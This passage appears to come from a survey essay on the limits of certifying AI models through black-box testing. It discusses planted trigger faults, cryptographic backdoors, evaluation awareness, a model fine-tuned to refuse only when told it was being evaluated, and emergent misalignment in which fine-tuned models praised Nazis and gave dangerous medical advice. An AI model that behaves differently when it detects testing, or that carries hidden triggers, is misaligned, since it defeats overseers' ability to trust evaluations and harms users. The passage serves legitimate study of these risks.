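Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. This version gives yes-or-no answers, stores numbers with limited precision, and has attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the input) that average only the positions with the highest score. The extra capacity consists of one attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the representation at each position. Four of these numbers record whether the bit at that position matches the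 trigger pattern, conflicts with it or is irrelevant. The new head gives conflicting positions the highest score, so it outputs 1 only if there are none. The other two numbers carry this result to the output, where it overrides the original answer.

Real language models have far more spare capacity than one attention head, so a tester can hardly use a model's size to rule out isolated errors. But the theorem covers every function that some setting of the weights computes, however unlikely training is to reach that setting. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier.

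### Allowing some mistakes

Tolerating a fixed number of mistakes barely helps. Suppose the trigger is a pattern in j of the b bits, so 2^(b − j) inputs contain it. A faulty circuit that gives the same answer to all of them can be wrong on at least half. Those j bits have 2^j possible patterns, and an example with one pattern can't reveal a circuit that fails only on another. Guaranteeing fewer than 2^(b − j − 1) mistakes therefore takes at least 2^j examples. With 100-bit inputs, a guarantee of at most a million mistakes would take about 6 × 10^23 examples.

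If the tester instead tolerates errors on a share e of all inputs, this lower bound no longer grows with input length. For e = 0.001, it is 256 examples. A number of examples proportional to log(class size)/e is always enough, and that number is manageable for these circuits and transformers. However, 0.1% of 2^100 inputs is still about 10^27 mistakes, which gives an attacker many to find. The share also counts every bit string equally, although most may never occur in real use.

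### Networks that check sums

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for isolated errors in networks they trained without planting such errors. Each network was a small transformer with about 205,000 parameters. It received two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and had to accept the sum if it was correct. During training, the networks also learned to predict the correct sum bits and carries, which should help them learn real addition.

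The researchers set aside a quarter of all pairs of numbers for a final test. Before that test, each network had to pass two fixed checks without error, one drawn from the training pairs and one from separate validation pairs. Each check contained up to 20,000 pairs. For each pair, the network had to accept the correct sum and reject every version of it with one bit changed. The researchers collected 150 passing networks for each length.

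| Length of numbers | Examples in final test | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The increase in faulty networks may come partly from the final test, which is about 360 times as large at 12 bits as at 8 and so has more chances to reveal an error.

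The networks' errors hardly overlapped. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks failed on the same test example, so catching all of them takes ten examples. Someone who knows where the errors are can choose those ten, but a tester drawing at random from the final test would need 3,010,601 examples, or 96% of it, for a 95% chance of catching all ten networks. One network failed on only one example, and a random sample must cover 95% of the test to have a 95% chance of including it.

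The researchers then narrowed the search to the correct sums and those with a change in one of the three highest bits. This cut the 10-bit test to 1,048,576 examples and retained 90% of the distinct errors. At 12 bits, a similar subset retained 80%, but one of the faulty networks made no errors on it.

These results count against a claim about every input but support one about average behaviour. Each 12-bit network passed a validation check of 280,000 examples. By the rule of three, this suggests an error rate below about 1 in 93,000, if we ignore that the examples came in groups of 14 and that the check could be repeated during training. The worst network made 292 errors in the final test, or about 1 in 201,000.

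### Adaptive tests and smaller claims

Wu and colleagues prove that choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help a tester much against rare errors in circuits, even if the tester also chooses inputs at random and only wants a rough count of the failures.

A coin toss decides whether a tester is given a circuit that never fails or one that fails on a hidden run of W consecutive inputs. The faulty circuit needs only enough gates to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, and that number of gates is proportional to b, the number of input bits. If the tester makes T queries and T × W is at most a quarter of all inputs, the queries have at most a 25% chance of hitting the run. When they miss it, both circuits give the same answers, so any single estimate of the number of failures is wrong by at least W/2 for one of them.

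For 64-bit inputs and a billion queries, W can be about 4.6 billion. The tester can't reliably distinguish that circuit from a perfect one, even though there are far more queries than bits in either circuit's description. On average, the faulty circuit fails on only 1 input in 4 billion. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but do not prove them.

A tester could certify only the model's behaviour near one input. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies whether any small change to an input would change a classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier divides a plane into two regions with a straight line. If the permitted changes form a diamond around the input, the tester needs to query only the input and the diamond's four corners, because a line that cuts off part of the diamond always cuts off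 a corner. If the permitted changes form a circle, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line could cut off a sliver between the tested points.

A slight relaxation solves the problem with the circle. The tester can query the corners of a polygon that lies between a circle of radius 1 and one of radius 1.01, which takes 23 points. If all of them get the same answer as the original input, no change within distance 1 alters the answer. Otherwise, some change within distance 1.01 does. But this relaxed test is still impossible for the class of functions that single out one point of the plane, since that point could always be one that the tester didn't query.

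### Systems that can answer differently next time

A certifying set works only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, examine what tests establish without this assumption. They distinguish prohibitions, such as "never reveal a password", from obligations, such as "be able to commit a transaction". A tester can refute a prohibition by observing the forbidden behaviour, but cannot verify one, since the system may have other behaviours the tester has not seen. Tests can verify an obligation, by showing that the system is able to do what is required, but cannot refute one.

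Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that a version of this holds even for a system with a single input, although people often explain it by the huge number of possible inputs. The system might respond differently the next time it receives the same input. Language models that choose their words at random have this problem. A developer can avoid it by making the model always choose the most probable word, in both testing and use.

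### A driver's test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, a few questions can certify an agent's behaviour in a whole environment, or even in infinitely many environments. They compare their method to a driving test.

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world. The main results apply to a rational agent, meaning one that always takes actions that maximise its expected total reward. They also require its reward to be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. The agent is aligned if every course of action that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's.

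One example is an agent that walks across a grid representing an island. The human's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. The test has two questions, each a choice between two paths. The first checks that the agent would rather go to the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and the second checks that it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. Any rational agent that answers both questions correctly and whose reward depends only on these three types of cell is aligned everywhere on the island.

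To construct such a test, the tester compares the best action in each state with each worse one and calculates how much more of each feature the best action leads to over time. The sum of these differences, weighted by the agent's weights, must be positive, so each comparison gives a linear inequality in the weights. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test only has to check the rest. If the agent can report its reward in individual states, the tester can instead recover all the weights from at most as many reports as there are features, much as d + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree d.

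Brown and colleagues also give a test that covers infinitely many environments with the same states and the same human reward. The tester builds two artificial environments. In each state, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of leading to the best state, so the agent should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, so it should gamble. If the agent does both, the state is worth between 0.55 and 0.65 to it. If the agent's values for all the states are this close to the human's, its choices will be close to optimal for the human in any environment with those states and that reward.

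The paper counts this as two queries, but each query obtains the agent's choice in every state. With 1,000 states, the tester sees 1,996 relevant choices, since the best and worst states don't need testing. The proof also divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent between all states. Such an agent could give all the right answers by luck and do anything elsewhere.

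In a driving simulator, the researchers generated tests from a simulated human's preferences. One test used only six of the 100 questions they had asked that human, and it classified every agent correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

### What breaks the driver's test

The test depends heavily on the list of features. Suppose the agent's reward also depends on gold, which the tester's list omits. The tester can't learn what the agent would do to get gold from two questions about an island without any. Brown and colleagues point out that features can be arbitrarily complex, so assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them need not be restrictive. But a list that can express every possible reward function needs as many features as there are states, and the tester then has to ask about every state, so the test is short only when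 the tester can justify a short list.

Rationality links the agent's answers to its conduct, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that this link holds in language models. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch an agent's actions and the agent may choose them at random.

A perfectly rational strategic agent could still pass the test if its reward depends on whether it is being tested and the tester has left that feature out. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even exhaustive questioning under test conditions may not expose such an agent.

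### Agarwal's statistical barrier

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs is impossible in general. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned model, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. According to Agarwal's statistical barrier, a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it can query only finitely many inputs. (A separate computational barrier concerns the difficulty of deciding the question even with the model's weights.)

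The paper illustrates this with models that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold. A model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, but only the first is aligned. Agarwal places all the queries outside that interval and concludes that no finite verifier can distinguish the two models.

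However, a tester who knows the standard would query 0.05, where the aligned model outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. The same query correctly shows whether a model is aligned for every other threshold except 0.05 itself, where the model is aligned but outputs 0. If the models were defined to output 1 at the threshold as well, this one query would decide every case.

Agarwal also derives a minimum range of aligned models that a sound verifier must reject. Any n queries leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more. The proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned models in the middle of such a gap, so the verifier must reject aligned models across a range of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). This requires choosing the boundary after the queries are fixed, whereas a company can normally set its standard before running the test.

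Even if a regulator sets the standard later, the tester could still beat this bound by choosing each query based on the earlier answers. Nine evenly spaced queries locate a model's threshold only to within 0.1, but nine queries that each halve the remaining range locate it to within about 0.002.

For other kinds of model, the theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs the tester queries, two models exist that agree on all of them but have different alignment scores. This assumption is close to the conclusion but doesn't quite imply it, because two models can have different scores while both pass or both fail, as almost all the pairs that remain after a query at 0.05 do. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that a correct and an incorrect model can agree on the tests, at least for circuits and simplified transformers with a little spare capacity. For classes like these, Agarwal's conclusion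 is sound if the tester sees only outputs and alignment means correct behaviour on every input. A finite number of tests is not enough by itself to establish the conclusion, since three points are enough to certify a parabola.

The definition of alignment in the threshold example is also weaker than correctness on every input, because a model may output 0 on 5% of the range. A tester who knew nothing about the hypothesis class could draw 59 inputs at random and certify the model if it output 1 on all of them. Agarwal counts this test as giving up soundness, because a misaligned model would still have up to a 5% chance of passing.

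## Theorems on models that differ only outside the tests

The faulty circuits that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis describe may err only on inputs that no user would send. A hidden fault does more harm when tests rarely reach it but users often do. Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester's estimate of the real-world failure rate can be when a model might have such a fault.

### A trigger that is common in use

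Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of inputs, called the trigger, where it behaves badly. An input is in the trigger with probability t under the test distribution and with a much larger probability, u, under the deployment distribution. The unsafe model's extra loss on trigger inputs is L.

Suppose the company's assistant may have a fault that makes it give dangerous advice about combining medicines. The volunteers who test it raise the subject in one in 10,000 conversations, so t = 0.0001. A pharmacy chain then puts the assistant on its website, where one in ten conversations is about combining medicines, so u = 0.1. If the faulty assistant's replies on this subject are always unacceptable and a sound assistant's never are, L = 1.

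Srivastava derives a lower bound on the tester's error with the two-point method, which turns estimation into a choice between two possibilities. A coin toss decides which of two models the tester gets. The tester runs n random tests and estimates the model's average loss in real use. The two models' true average losses differ by uL, so we can treat any estimate as a guess that the tester has the model whose true loss is nearer. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least uL/2.

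With probability (1 − t)^n, none of the n inputs is in the trigger. Both models then give the same outputs, so the tester can only guess, and is wrong half the time. The overall chance of a wrong guess is therefore at least (1 − t)^n / 2. Multiplying this by uL/2 gives

expected error ≥ (uL/4)(1 − t)^n

This bound is an average over the coin toss, so the expected error is at least this large for one of the two models. In the pharmacy example, the expected error after 1,000 tests is at least 0.025 × 0.905 = 0.0226, or 2.26 percentage points.

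A slightly more careful argument doubles the bound. When no test hits the trigger, the tester gives the same estimate for both models, so the two errors add up to at least uL and average at least uL/2. This raises the bound for the pharmacy to 0.045. A tester who ran no tests and always answered "5%" would be off by exactly 0.05 for either model, so a thousand clean tests can hardly improve on no tests.

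Srivastava's bound falls to 0.0092 after 10,000 tests and to 0.0012 after 30,000, but choosing better tests helps far more than adding tests. If the company could sample conversations from the pharmacy's website, 29 of them would give it a 95% chance of encountering the trigger.

The result complements the upper bound for distribution shift, which adds the total variation distance to the test failure rate. The faulty assistant fails in 0.01% of test conversations, and the distance between the test and use distributions is at least 9.99 percentage points. The bound therefore allows a failure rate of 10% in use, which is the faulty assistant's actual rate. Without further information, the company can't drop the distance term.

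### Choosing the tests adaptively

An adaptive tester who guesses that the trigger is about medicines might find the fault in one conversation by asking about them. For the worst case, Srivastava uses a trigger with no subject to guess. A hash function assigns each possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of the inputs whose numbers are below t.

The hash function comes from a family in which the numbers assigned to any n different inputs are independent. Each new input therefore has probability t of being in the trigger, regardless of how the tester chooses it or which inputs came before, and the chance that at least one of n inputs is in the trigger is at most nt. Until one is, every output matches the safe model's, so the outputs don't help the tester choose the next input.

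The resulting lower bound on the expected error is (tL/4)(1 − nt). It contains t instead of u because a trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. With t = 0.0001, L = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.0000225, about a thousandth of the passive bound. It also holds only if real use involves far more inputs than the tester can try. Otherwise the tester could check the common ones directly.

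Choosing test inputs cleverly can't reliably find a rare fault, as Wu and colleagues found for circuits. The theorem does not show that this method would miss a fault that users meet every day. A fault can be both common in use and hard to find only if something steers real inputs into the hidden trigger. Srivastava proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that someone with a secret key could make every input in real use a trigger, and that no efficient tester who sees only outputs and lacks the key could tell the unsafe model from a safe one.

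An attacker who planted a fault might be in that position. Snow and questions about medicines are different, because people can think of them in advance.

### What a pass identifies

Santos-Grueiro asks what a tester could conclude from unlimited repetitions of the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of data. The sides of a rectangle are not identifiable from its area. A 2 × 6 rectangle and a 3 × 4 rectangle both have an area of 12, so measuring the area more precisely doesn't distinguish them.

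The unknown quantity here is a hypothesis about the model's alignment, which specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. Tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test results. Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite part of the possible interactions.
- The model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
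- Two hypotheses exist that agree on everything the tests cover and differ elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no rule for deciding between the two hypotheses from transcripts of behavioural tests does better than guessing. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. Each reply in the tests has the same probability under both hypotheses, so each transcript does too.

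The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem mainly serves to distinguish this problem from a shortage of data. In Srivastava's notation, t = 0 here, so the bound stays at uL/4 however large n becomes.

Untested inputs cause this problem even when a model cannot recognise a test, and evaluation awareness makes it harder to fix. Testers normally fill a gap in coverage by writing new scenarios, but if every new scenario contains the same cue, they never observe how the model behaves without it. The cue does not have to prove that the input is a test. A regular feature of how testers format their prompts could be enough.

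Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. A robust agent always avoids the lava, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, the failure rates were:

| Agent | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
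| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional agent failed on nearly every layout without guardrails, so a tester who removed them from even a few layouts would almost certainly have caught the failure. Running more episodes with guardrails would have revealed nothing. But in practice, testers have no list of the cues a model might be using.

A pass therefore narrows the possibilities to a set of hypotheses about the model that predict the same test results, but it doesn't show which one is true. The company can still certify the failure rate on the test distribution, because every hypothesis in the set predicts the same rate. It can't certify a claim that is true under only some of them, which probably includes any claim that the model has a good disposition.

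Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the model is being tested. If tests and use are equally probable beforehand, I ranges from 0 for useless cues to about 0.69 for cues that always reveal the setting, and the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I).

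Limiting the difference to one percentage point this way requires an I of at most 0.00005, and the bound is uninformative once I reaches 0.5. The formula gives only an upper limit on the difference, so a model may have excellent cues and not use them.

### Predicting an agent from its world model

Knowing only that a model belongs to some set can still be useful if the members have something in common. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an agent's behaviour in one environment implies about its decisions in another. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and that it picks the decision with the highest expected utility given those beliefs.

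They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment. They call this grounding. The observer sees the same effects, including the resulting utility, and can therefore predict what the agent will do in training, but becomes uncertain when something in the environment changes.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery depends on the treatment, on whether the patient's blood pressure is in a certain range, and on unrecorded differences that divide patients into five equally common types. A clinic wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure into that range.

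Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the training data but predict different effects for the drug. The last three columns show which treatments lead to recovery.

| Patient type | In range without the drug? | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | No | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
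| 3 | No | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. For patients on the drug, if the AI believes model A, it expects treatment 1 to work for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%, so it still prefers treatment 1. If it believes model B, it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it switches to treatment 0. The AI behaves the same way in training whichever model it believes.

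The observer can still bound the preference gap, which is the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 according to the AI's beliefs. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already in the range. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half, so these patients contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%, so they contribute between −0.6 and 0.6.

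The gap is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this as two lower bounds, −0.4 for the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 for the reverse. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any data the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the AI's behaviour narrows the range, but not enough for the observer to predict its choice.

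### When the observer can rule out a decision

The observer can rule out a decision if some alternative is better even when we assume the worst about the alternative and the best about the decision. Let v be the share of training cases that already had the new value, here a blood pressure in the range. Let y₁ and y₀ be the average utilities of treatments 1 and 0 in those cases. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the AI will not choose treatment 0 if

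v y₁ > v y₀ + (1 − v)

The left side is calculated as if treatment 1 never works in the remaining cases, and the right side as if treatment 0 always does. In the example, v is 0.4, and the condition fails because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. With the same success rates, if 80% of patients had already been in the range, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

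Since utility is between 0 and 1, the condition can hold only if v is above one half. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if the new situation was already the usual one in training. Bellot and colleagues also prove the converse, that whenever their general condition fails, there are two world models that fit all the data and lead to opposite choices. The general condition also accounts for what the agent knows about the particular case.

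Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, because the observer can use the most informative bound from each. Knowing the causal structure also helps. If the AI believed that nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect the drug to make all patients respond like those whose blood pressure is already in the range, and it would choose treatment 1.

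If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Partial information about the change may also not be enough to rule one out. Suppose the AI moves to an older population where 90% of patients have blood pressure in the range, compared with 40% in training, and nobody knows why. For patients in the range, the lower bounds are about −0.55 and −1.

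Weaker assumptions about the AI give looser bounds. If its beliefs about training can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.6 and −0.9. (Bellot and colleagues searched for these bounds by random sampling and found −0.55 and −0.88.) If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded one at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known connection between the AI's goal and the recorded utility, both bounds are −1, and its behaviour gives no information about what it will do.

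### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some of an agent's beliefs remain completely hidden under these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if, according to the agent's world model, the person's expected utility would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. The fairness gap is the difference between the two expected utilities.

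The data show how each group fared under a decision, but not how the same people would have fared as members of the other group. If 70% of a group do well, the gap for that group can therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

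The introduction to the paper puts beliefs about harm in the same category, but its theorem on harm is less pessimistic. A treatment harms a patient if the patient would have recovered under a default treatment but does not recover under this one. In the medical example, with treatment 0 as the default, only 40% of patients would have recovered anyway, so the AI must believe that treatment 1 harms at most 40%. The data also allow it to believe that treatment 1 harms nobody. (The general formula in the paper seems to contain a misprint, since it implies that when two treatments both always work, each harms everyone.)

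### What the theorems assume

| Theorem | What the tester sees | What the model could be | Does more of the same evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava, passive bound | Outputs on n random test inputs | Safe, or unsafe only on a trigger | Yes, if t is above zero |
| Santos-Grueiro | The whole distribution of test results | Any policy, including one that responds to cues about testing | No |
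| Bellot and colleagues | The effects of every decision in training, including the utility | An agent that maximises this utility and has correct beliefs about training | No, but new environments can |

Santos-Grueiro allows any policy that fits the tests, so the model could do anything outside them. Bellot and colleagues get a positive result by assuming much more about the model. They assume it maximises a known utility, which limits how it can behave outside the tests and in some cases is enough to rule out a dangerous decision.

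The extra assumption is hardest to justify in the cases where people most want a guarantee. A schemer's real goal differs from the one its developers observe, and the bounds become useless when the two are unrelated. Honest agents can also be unpredictable, as the medical AI shows. Its goal is for patients to recover, it understands its training environment perfectly and it isn't hiding anything, yet an observer still can't predict which treatment it will choose for patients on the new drug. Even with evidence that an agent has a good disposition, an observer would still need evidence about its beliefs.

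### How often trained models are like this

All three papers describe what could happen, but a company wants to know how likely it is. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Santos-Grueiro similarly does not claim that a compliant model is deceptive. A company with good reason to think hidden triggers are very rare could reasonably accept a model even though these theorems leave open the possibility that it has one.

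The tests give the company almost no such reason. Suppose the company initially assigns a 1% probability to its assistant having the fault with medicines. After 1,000 clean tests, Bayes' rule lowers this to 0.91%, and the expected failure rate from the fault on the pharmacy's website is about 0.09%. If the initial probability is 50%, it falls to 47.5%, and the expected failure rate is 4.75%. The final probability depends almost entirely on the initial one, so the company needs other evidence about how often training produces such models.

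One argument for assigning a low prior probability to a model behaving differently in tests is that training favours simple functions, and such behaviour needs extra machinery. Santos-Grueiro replies with an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model with public weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples taught the model to output "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new user prompts.

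The experiment shows that such a policy is easy to learn when the training data reward it. It provides little evidence about whether training would produce one without that reward, as the argument from simplicity concerns. The model also depended heavily on the exact wording of its cue. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the system prompts, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them.

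Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *EvalDetectBench*, that ordinary models can recognise tests. They asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors.

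Even a score of 0.76 implies that I is at least 0.047 for these transcripts. That is over 900 times the level at which Santos-Grueiro's bound would limit the difference in behaviour to one percentage point. However, the public transcripts may not resemble any company's real traffic, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple classifier to separate benchmark questions from real chats based on the activations of six models with public weights. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was already present before any fine-tuning.

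The classifier may have partly detected differences in subject or style, but a model could also use those as cues. At least 93.9% of each model's replies did not mention being tested, so a tester looking for such remarks would miss most of whatever awareness there is.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their ability to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model seem largely able to make this distinction, but that evaluation awareness has "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which removing models' awareness of being tested reliably increased their misbehaviour, so the original tests in those experiments had understated it.

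Neither finding gives the company a number to use as its starting probability, but they suggest that it should make its tests as similar to real use as possible, which would bring t closer to u. The company can do this for a pharmacy's website by copying real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that this may be impossible for some of the most serious risks, because they arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it was being tested, however realistic the details were.

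## Experiments on how trained behaviour spreads beyond the examples

A company can learn from a few labelled examples how a model will behave on many other inputs if a model that misbehaves in one kind of situation usually misbehaves in others too. Researchers look for such links between behaviours by fine-tuning a model (training a finished model further on a small set of examples) and measuring how its behaviour changes on inputs unlike those examples. The results also help the company choose a starting probability for a hidden fault, because they show which unintended faults training can produce.

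### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model with public weights.

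The original experiment had two controls. One used secure code in reply to the same requests. The other kept exactly the same insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment, and the second result shows that the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's conduct makes sense without malicious intentions.

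These results support inference from few examples. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions, a tester who samples 14 independent answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, even without knowing about the insecure code. But the training data contained no praise of Nazis and no medical advice, so a developer who examined it and then checked only whether the model had learned to write bad code would have missed most of the harm.

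The loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole reason that models fine-tuned on insecure code become broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this explanation with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the safety-trained version.

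### How far the bundle extends

If all these behaviours had a single internal cause, evidence about one would be strong evidence about the rest. Soligo and colleagues looked for such a cause in a model's activations. They computed a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) from average differences between a misaligned model's activations, then removed it from every layer as the model ran. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. However, all of these models were adapted from one released model, so these results do not show that models with different origins would share the direction.

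*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar overlap in three separately fine-tuned versions of a smaller model. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same places in all three versions.

The shared direction seems to depend on the format of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting datasets from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping their content reduced misalignment by an average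 of 52.5%.

One group of researchers proposes that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. To test this, they measured how far 822 real user prompts, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, were from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

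That correlation makes prediction look easier than it is, because the researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the layer with the best result. In three of the four datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could make harmful answers easier to give. The insecure-code dataset showed no strong relationship between the two, so open-endedness isn't the full explanation.

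I think the distance measure is more useful for choosing tests than for certifying what happens far from the training data. A developer who suspects a particular dataset could focus tests on prompts close to it. Measuring that distance requires the dataset and the original model's activations, and most outside testers have neither.

### Good behaviour also spreads

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, asked whether training on good conduct spreads in the same way. Their dataset consists of realistic conversations that each call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, using 5% these conversations and 95% standard data. A comparison model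 received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 statistically significant improvements and 3 significant declines. Shared subject matter doesn't explain the gains. When they added only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. When they left out health and science conversations, it still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

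In the same study, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of existing OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on many alignment evaluations, and the results are a reason not to infer much from any one evaluation. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. This was reliably above zero, but squaring it suggests that one score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in another. A single common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation among all the scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

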